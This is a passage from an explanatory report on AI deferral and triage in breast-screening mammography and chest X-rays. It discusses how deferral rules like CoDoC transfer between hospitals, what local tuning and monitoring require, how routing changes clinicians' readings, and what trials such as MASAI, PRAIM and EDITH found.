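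Hsu and colleagues also suspect underspecification. Many models can do equally well on one hospital's data while relying on different image features, and only some of those features are useful at other hospitals. Testing on more cases from the original hospital won't show which models rely on the wrong features.

### CoDoC with new patients and new readers

CoDoC did improve results in a test on American women, but only after its designers had tuned it on local data. Dvijotham and colleagues tuned the rule on 8,783 examinations, 139 of them with cancer, and tested it on another 8,981, 174 with cancer.

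| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| Model alone | 48.3% | 86.3% |
| CoDoC, set to raise sensitivity | 56.9% | 87.5% |
| CoDoC, set to raise specificity | 50.0% | 91.2% |

The second setting would have reduced recalls from 127 to 96 per 1,000 women, with radiologists reading fewer than half of the examinations. The 6.9-point gain in sensitivity over the radiologist is less certain. It represents only 12 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 13.2 points.

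Across all cancers, the radiologist was 1.7 points more sensitive than the model, but deferral raised the model's sensitivity by 8.6 points. Most of the gain came from picking the right cases to defer, and CoDoC learned to pick them from the local examinations. The test therefore doesn't show how well the British version would have worked in America with its cut-offs unchanged. The American radiologists also had tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to build a layered image of the breast. Some of their advantage on deferred cases may have come from those extra images, so a hospital without them might gain less from deferral.

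It is unclear whether the model had trained on images from this population. One passage of the preprint says it had not, and that its accuracy clearly fell there. But the main results table lists the same figures under a dataset that the preprint elsewhere describes as training data. A related abstract, *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023), supports the first description, since it mentions a new population on which the model did significantly worse, but it does not identify the dataset. If the model had trained on this population, the test is much weaker evidence about new hospitals.

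According to both the preprint and the abstract, CoDoC beat the model and the clinician on the new population after tuning on 40 local cases, far fewer than the few hundred that Dvijotham and Cemgil call typical. In the local tuning data, 1.6% of examinations showed cancer, so a random sample of 40 would contain no cancers more than half the time. Even if a hospital selected 40 cases that included 20 cancers, its estimate of the readers' sensitivity would be very rough. The reported result still depends on tuning with local data, even if the amount is small.

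The British test on unseen readers, described in the previous section, comes closer to showing transfer without new data. The 95% confidence intervals for its average gains in sensitivity and specificity both exclude zero. But the model and the screening programme stayed the same, so the test doesn't show what would happen if several parts of the product changed at once.

### How many cancers does a hospital need?

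Local tuning can fail simply because the hospital has too few cancers. In New York, CoDoC's tuning set contained 26. If readers catch 80% of 26 cancers, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 26) = 0.154

Their true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 95%. Deferral depends on their sensitivity to cancers among the cases the rule might defer, and that estimate is even less precise because it rests on fewer cancers. If 9 of the 26 cancers are among those cases, the margin of error is about 26 points, so a 20-point advantage over the model could be due to chance.

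The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of cancers, so halving it takes four times as many cancers. A margin of 5 points requires about 246 cancers, or some 35,000 women screened if 7 in every 1,000 have cancer. Specificity is much easier to measure. After one year, a hospital that screens 10,000 women a year could estimate its readers' specificity to within about half a point, but their sensitivity only to within 9 points.

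Tests of whether a model still works at a new site have the same limit. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on 207 women from one outside source and 58 from another. The model did worse at describing the edges of a mass, and somewhat worse at telling malignant masses from harmless ones. The confidence intervals for the second task overlapped at all sites, so the study can't establish whether that second decline was real, and a sample of 58 women could miss even a substantial drop.

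### What a hospital can do about it

Recalibration, which adjusts the scores to fit local patients, is the easiest remedy. It would completely fix the hypothetical scanner problem. But the usual methods don't change how patients are ranked, so they would not have helped at UCLA, where the ranking had become less accurate.

A hospital can make a rough correction before it knows any outcomes. In the scanner example, the rule originally deferred patients between the 70th and 90th percentiles of scores. The second hospital could defer patients between the same percentiles of its own scores. This works only if its patients are similar to the first hospital's. If disease is twice as common at the second hospital, the uncertain patients there will lie roughly between the 55th and 81st percentiles, and the rule won't defer those below the 70th.

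Refitting the deferral region on local scores, readings and outcomes deals with more of the problem, because it also accounts for the local readers. But it can't create complementarity, so the ceiling test from the third section is useful for deciding whether to refit. In the scanner example, the old rule adds no accuracy, but the ceiling is still 4 points, so new cut-offs are worth fitting. If the ceiling is also close to zero, the hospital needs a different model or information beyond the score.

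A cautious hospital can defer every case to clinicians until it has local data. It can collect that data in a silent trial, where the model scores images in the background and nobody acts on its answers, so its mistakes don't put patients at risk. UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2026) summarises a year-long silent trial at five British hospitals, in which a model tried to identify likely normal X-rays among more than 63,000 chest X-rays. The model had high sensitivity and missed few clinically significant abnormalities, but it flagged most X-rays as abnormal, so clinicians would still have had to read most of them.

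Clinicians must not see the model's scores during a silent trial, or their recorded decisions will no longer show what they would have done alone. The main drawback is delay, since missed cancers may not be diagnosed for years. Hospitals with good archives can shorten the wait by running the model on old images with known outcomes, as Hsu and colleagues did. Those images may come from scanners the hospital has since replaced, so the scores are still worth checking in a short silent trial on current patients.

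Once a rule is in use, the hospital has to watch for changes. It can see the share of cases deferred and the share flagged immediately. In the scanner example, the share deferred would have fallen from 20% to 10%. Small changes are harder to spot. At the two breast-screening services, large differences from week to week made drift difficult to detect. If a service screens 500 women a week and recalls 5% of them in the long run, chance alone will move the weekly rate between about 3% and 7%.

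A hospital can't tell from either share whether its readers would still do worse than the model on the cases the model keeps, because nobody reads those cases. It can send a random sample of them to clinicians, but this is a slow way to find missed cancers. Suppose the model clears 6,000 women a year and clinicians check 5% of them. If one cleared woman in 1,000 has cancer, the 300 checked women will probably include none. Such a sample is better for catching sudden failures, such as a software update that makes the model clear obviously abnormal images.

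### Would a group make the rule more stable?

The DREAM and CoDoC studies did not test whether group decisions help a deferral rule keep its accuracy gains at a new hospital. DREAM had consensus readings only from Sweden, and at UCLA a single radiologist read each examination. CoDoC deferred to double reading only in Britain, and its American tests used single readers.

Deferring to a group should help somewhat. Kurvers and colleagues found that pooling reduces the differences between individual readers, so a rule tuned on group decisions should depend less on who is on duty. But pooling does not correct shifted scores, and it may not reduce differences between whole hospitals. Suppose each reader is right on 60% of deferred cases at one hospital and 70% at another, with independent errors. A majority vote of three is right on 64.8% at the first and 78.4% at the second, so the difference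 grows from 10 points to 13.6. If the readers are instead right on 75% and 85%, the difference shrinks only slightly, to 9.6 points. Deferred images are often hard, so readers' accuracy on them may well be in the lower range.

Groups also follow local procedures. Two hospitals with equally good readers can reach different decisions if one recalls every woman whom either reader flags and the other sends disagreements to arbitration. A deferral rule tuned on the first hospital's decisions would overestimate how often clinicians at the second raise false alarms, and would leave the model some cases that they would decide better.

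## What happens when cases are routed in working clinics?

Even a rule fitted to a hospital's own records depends on the assumption that its clinicians will decide the same way once the rule is in use. The retrospective tests in earlier sections depended on it too, because they used the decision a clinician had made about each deferred image years before, when she read it among all the others. With the rule in use, she may decide differently because the model now handles many of the easy images, disease may be more common among the rest, and she may know that the model was unsure.

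Trials in working clinics have had encouraging results in breast screening, but radiologists in the largest trials still looked at every image. Most of the evidence is therefore about using models to sort cases and advise radiologists, not about strict deferral.

### How the mix of images changes

The German PRAIM study suggests how much a deferral rule could change the mix of cases radiologists read. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed the examinations of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. A commercial model tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. Screening found cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women overall, but in 14 of every 1,000 whose examinations were not tagged. If a rule removed the tagged examinations, cancer would therefore be more than twice as common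 in those left for radiologists as in screening overall. The increase would be smaller if the rule also removed the most suspicious examinations, like the one Leibig and colleagues simulated.

A small change in how clinicians read deferred cases can cancel a calculated gain. In the British test, CoDoC deferred roughly a third of the women to double reading and produced about seven fewer false alarms per 1,000 women than double reading alone. If the readers had recalled two more of every 100 healthy women in that third, nearly all of the gain would have disappeared.

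Radiologists may read mammograms better in the clinic than in experiments. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review of 16 studies. In experiments with a test set of mammograms, models ranked the images better than radiologists did, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.81. Models performed only about as well as the radiologists who originally read the images in screening. The two comparisons used different images, which could also explain the results.

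### When disease becomes more common

People searching images tend to miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of it in airport security and mammography screening. By this account, readers should catch a larger share of the cancers in a deferred pile than they did before deferral, and they might also recall more healthy women.

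Pesenti and colleagues found a different pattern in their own experiment. They asked 226 people recruited online to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90% smooth galaxies and one saw 10%. The images came from the same pool in all three groups, so only the mix differed. Nobody told the participants the mix or whether their answers were right.

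| Share of smooth galaxies shown | Smooth galaxies classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

Participants did worst on the kind of case they saw most often, whereas the prevalence effect would have made them worst on the rare kind. The researchers suspect a habit known from multiple-choice exams. A student who has answered "B" five times in a row starts to doubt the sixth "B" because she expects the answers to be mixed. In an analysis the researchers call exploratory, they looked at the two groups that saw mostly one kind of case. Participants who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were wrong more often than those who changed after a short run.

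The experiment differs greatly from radiology. The participants were not experts and had no reason to expect one kind of galaxy more than the other, while a radiologist in a screening programme knows that nearly every mammogram is normal. She is used to a lopsided mix, so when a rule starts deferring cases, her mix changes in the opposite direction from the participants'.

In tests on chest X-rays, the researchers trained three deferral rules to find collapsed lungs, which appeared in only 3.2% of the training images. When the rules deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing collapsed lungs. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, collapsed lungs would appear in about 12% to 16% of the deferred images, four or five times the share that the clinician reading them is used to.

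The two explanations lead to opposite predictions for such a reader. She should call disease more readily if she adapts to the new mix, but if she still expects the old one, she may start to doubt herself after several positive cases and call too few cases positive. Which tendency is stronger could change over the first weeks of use. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling readers that the deferred cases may be unevenly mixed, which takes little effort, but they did not test whether it helps.

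### When the reader knows where a case came from

Readers who receive a deferred image can also infer that the model had low confidence in its answer. This may influence their judgment, as may the answer itself if they can see it. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues (2022) in which showing people the model's prediction on deferred cases pulled their judgment towards it. Hiding the prediction avoids this, but readers can still infer low confidence from being sent the case.

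Sossavi and colleagues tested the effect of telling second readers whether the first reader was the model or a radiologist. In their experiment, described in the first section, four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women and could see the first reader's marks on the images. They were told who the first reader was for a random half of the cases. They corrected an error by the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew and in 13.6% when they didn't.

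These percentages combine human and machine first readers, so they don't isolate the effect of learning that a model had read the images. A separate analysis compared human and model first readings that were equally right or wrong. The second reader's odds of reaching the correct answer were about twice as high after the model's reading as after a colleague's, mainly because second readers more readily dismissed the model's false alarms.

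Second readers also overruled the model 13 times when it had correctly marked a cancer, but never overruled a colleague who had done so. Distrust of the model could explain this, but they made the mistake about as often when they hadn't been told the source (six times) as when they had (seven). The model raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did, and a correct mark is easy to overlook among wrong ones. Sossavi and colleagues also mention that some of the model's boxes fitted the lesions poorly.

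About 39% of the women in this test had cancer, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable than the rates, which are unlikely to apply to routine screening.

### What MASAI found

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, provides the strongest evidence on sorting. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with a model. They excluded 19 from the analysis.

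The model scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, but it did not decide any case alone.

| | With the model | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
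| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures for cancers found at screening come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports 44.2% fewer readings. That is about what the design implies, because around 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. This gives an average of 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a reduction of 45%.

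The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would rise, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate with the model was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial only narrowly ruled out a 20% increase. With about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, it cannot show that the model prevented any.

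The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it came from extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises if interval cancers fall or if screening finds more cancers while interval cancers stay the same.

Random assignment should have made the two groups equally likely to have cancer, yet doctors diagnosed about 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women in the group screened with the model. Some of these would presumably have been found at the next screening round, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others may be overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis is less likely to explain all of them because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which are more likely to be harmless. The group screened with the model also had fewer interval cancers that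 were large (38 against 48) or of a more aggressive type (43 against 59), although the researchers present these counts as descriptive only.

Radiologists found more cancers with the model without a higher rate of false alarms. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, covered in *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women when they used the model and 2.0% when they did not, and 1.5% of women in both groups had a false alarm.

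### What produced the gain?

Moving nine in ten examinations from two readers to one should reduce the number of cancers found if everyone reads as before. But MASAI's radiologists found more cancers than double reading did, so they must have read differently, or benefited from the software's marks, by enough to make up for the missing second readings.

A simulation in Victoria, Australia, shows how large a loss they had to make up. Two radiologists there read each mammogram, and a third, who can see both opinions, settles disagreements. Researchers used records of 149,105 screening examinations to calculate what would have happened under several arrangements, including one that sent 90% of examinations to a single reader. In the results below, no reader could see the model's output.

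| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change in human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 79.8% | 96.0% | none |
| Model alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | −100% |
| Model replaces the second reader | 82.3% | 96.3% | −48% |
| Sorting to one reader or two | 77.2% | 95.7% | −46% |
| Strict deferral | 81.7% | 96.6% | −81% |

Sorting lowered both sensitivity and specificity. To match current practice, readers would have had to see the model's output and use it to correct themselves in about 15% of disagreements, without ever adopting one of its errors. The Swedish programme and its software are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the marks and scores contributed more to MASAI's cancer detection than the sorting did.

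Cancer detection rose with AI support in two studies that did not sort cases. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in South Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, adding the software's support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women. In PRAIM, detection rose while two radiologists continued to read every examination. MASAI had no group in which the model chose the number of readers without showing them its marks, so it is not known how much of its result came from routing.

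Strict deferral did well in the Australian simulation. The model cleared the women with the lowest scores and recalled those with the highest, and the usual two or three readers decided the rest. Compared with current practice, this found 25 more cancers and caused 779 fewer false alarms, with a fifth of the readings. But the result is a retrospective calculation, like CoDoC's, and it did not account for how the prevalence of cancer would change among the examinations left to readers.

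The researchers tested what would happen if readers saw the model's output and sometimes followed it, whether it was right or wrong. With strict deferral, the readers' results moved closer to those of the model alone, which removed much of the gain in sensitivity. Replacing the second reader was less vulnerable to this effect, because only the third reader could be influenced. Sensitivity would have fallen below current practice only if that reader had changed about 30% of the decisions on which they and the model disagreed.

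Which reader the model replaces also matters. In a Danish simulation, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, replacing either the first or the second reader with the model removed about half of the readings. The second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first, so the researchers expected to find fewer cancers when the model replaced the second reader.

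### PRAIM: a tag and an alert

PRAIM is the closest strict deferral has come to large-scale use, although radiologists still decide every case. It uses a later version of the product from Vara, the company behind Leibig and colleagues' simulation, and Vara also took part in the study. As in that simulation, the model classifies an examination only when its confidence is high. A radiologist using the software sees a "normal" tag on the least suspicious examinations. On the most suspicious ones, about 1.5% of the total, she sees no tag at first. If she rates such an examination as unsuspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and she can change her mind or reject the alert.

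Showing the alert only after the radiologist has formed an opinion protects her first reading from the model's influence. Most sessions in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment lacked this protection.

In the group read with the software, the alert appeared for 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077, recalled 541 women and found 204 cancers, about one in eight of the cancers in that group. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were in the examinations where they rejected the alert.

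After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, so overdiagnosis is a bigger concern in this study than in MASAI.

The adjustment matters because PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and some based that choice on the tag. They read the examinations tagged normal in the new viewer, where they could go through them quickly one after another, then switched to their old viewer for the rest. One reason was that the new viewer at first lacked a way to enlarge all four images together, which helps with difficult cases. The researchers had not planned for this switching and had to change their analysis.

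Before statistical adjustment, the recall rate was higher with the software, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, so the finding that recalls did not rise depends on that adjustment. The researchers checked it in several ways, including a placebo analysis that should have shown no effect and showed almost none. Still, busy people reorganised their day around a label on a worklist, which is the kind of effect that retrospective tests miss.

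### The British trial

EDITH, the trial under way in the United Kingdom, may separate some of these effects. Early reports, such as the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*, gave its size as nearly 700,000 women and said that it would test five AI platforms. The current plan in the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) is for 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial assigns them at random to three groups:

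- Two specialists read the images without a model, as now.
- The model looks for cancers that a specialist may have missed after she has read the images.
- The model rates the likelihood of cancer before anyone reads the images. One specialist checks those with a low likelihood, and two check those with a high one.

The information sheet promises that someone will look at every image and that at least two experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. This presumably means that one specialist can clear a woman but cannot recall her alone.

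Comparing the second group with the first will show what a late check by the model adds. The third group will again mix two effects, because specialists will see the model's rating and also work with a different number of colleagues. The researchers will count interval cancers, measure workload and ask staff how they feel about the software, but the results are some years away.

The table sets out who decides in each arrangement when the model is confident. It includes the AITIC trial from the first section.

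| | Model confident of no cancer | Model confident of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist | Two radiologists |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, who may see a "normal" tag | Two radiologists, with an alert if one is about to clear the case |
| EDITH, late check | Specialists | Specialists, after the model points out what they may have missed |
| EDITH, sorting | One specialist | Two specialists |
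| Australian simulation of strict deferral | The model | The model |
| AITIC | The model | Two radiologists |

Software is also in routine use at clinics in the United States and Hungary and in the breast screening programme of the Danish capital region, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. In Denmark, reading work fell by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%, while detection rose by about one cancer per 1,000 women.

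### Leaving normal images to the model

PRAIM offers the most detailed evidence for mammography on whether anyone needs to read images that the model is confident are normal, because radiologists read them anyway. Among the 262,055 examinations the model tagged normal, they recalled 3,067 women and found 45 cancers. If nobody had read these examinations, the programme would have missed those cancers, 1.6% of the 2,881 it found, but it would have spared 3,022 healthy women a recall and saved more than 520,000 readings.

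The short follow-up matters less here than elsewhere. Some women with a normal tag will have developed interval cancers, but the radiologists missed those cancers too, so those women would have had the same result without the radiologists.

Eisemann and colleagues worked through this scenario for the group read with the software. Detection would still be 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would be 15.0% lower. They put the reduction in work at 56.7%, the share of examinations with the tag. The reduction in reading time would be smaller, about 46%, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 seconds on the others. The scenario assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did before.

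Other mammography evidence is broadly consistent with this. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues calculated in an early study, described in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, that leaving the lowest-scoring examinations unread would cut the reading workload by 17% and miss 1% of cancers. The Stockholm trial that replaced one of two readers also estimated that detection would have been 2% lower than with two radiologists if the model alone had picked out the suspicious examinations (95% confidence interval, 7% lower to 4% higher). In AITIC, where the model actually cleared women alone, detection rose.

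Chest X-rays are harder to clear than screening mammograms because the model has to rule out many diseases instead of one. If it missed each of 14 findings in one of every 1,000 images it cleared, up to 14 in every 1,000 cleared images could contain a missed finding. Setting the model to be more cautious reduces misses, but it then clears fewer images. In the silent trial at five British hospitals, described in the previous section, the model missed few important abnormalities but flagged most of the X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model does best alone when it is confident of a normal result, but this applies to individual findings, not to whole images.

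### What the rules allow

Official positions in European breast screening are still based on a person reading each image. Germany's binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read every mammogram. Vara's software has a CE mark, the certification a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, but as a product that sorts examinations in advance to help radiologists. That mark doesn't entitle a screening programme to drop its readers. The European Commission's recommendations do not cover images that nobody reads, and EDITH's organisers, writing in May 2026, ruled such images out of the trial.

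Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define where AI-supported reading could replace double reading, once the benefits, risks and legal consequences have been assessed. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* includes a version of screening in which the model does the initial reading without a radiologist.

### The case for and against

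The main argument for letting the model clear images alone is that it would reduce radiologists' workload. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* says that a shortage of breast radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries. In PRAIM, radiologists made about 11,600 readings of tagged examinations for each cancer they found. Second readings in England find one extra cancer per 1,280 readings, about nine times that rate. Radiologists who stopped reading tagged examinations could spend the time on difficult ones, or on women who are waiting for a diagnosis.

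A given version of a model will also score an image the same way on a Friday evening as on a Monday morning, and at any hospital with the same equipment. This consistency lasts only until the next update, and the manufacturer of the models used in PRAIM updated them three times in about 20 months.

Consistency also has a drawback, because a model that misses one kind of cancer will miss it in every woman who has it. Sossavi and colleagues cite research by van Winkel and colleagues, who found that a model tended to miss very small lesions without calcium deposits, while radiologists more often missed larger ones with them. Radiologists are best placed to catch the cancers the model typically misses, but they can't do so if nobody reads the images it clears.

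How to weigh missed cancers against false alarms is a value judgement. By PRAIM's figures, leaving these examinations to the model avoids about 67 needless recalls for each cancer missed. A programme that considers a missed cancer 15 times as bad as a false alarm would therefore leave them to the model. Giving equal weight to sensitivity and specificity makes a missed cancer about 159 times as bad as a false alarm in this population, so a programme that did this would keep having radiologists read the examinations unless it also placed a high value on their time.

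It is harder to use numbers to decide who is responsible for a missed cancer. When two radiologists miss one, the woman can ask who read her images and whether they took reasonable care. If no person read them, the fault might lie with the manufacturer, the hospital that chose the cut-off, or the programme that allowed the arrangement, and each could blame the others. A programme would need to agree on who is responsible before the first cancer is missed, and to tell women beforehand that a person may not look at their images. EDITH allows women to opt out of having a model analyse their images, even though a specialist also reads them.

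Keeping one human reader for the images the model considers normal, as MASAI did, seems to avoid most of these objections, but that reader may be a weak check. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal. They found one cancer in about 7,700 tagged examinations when at least one of the two radiologists used the software, and one in about 4,300 when neither did. The difference rests on only 45 cancers, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software, so it may not be real. But it would be expected if people look less carefully at an image already tagged normal.
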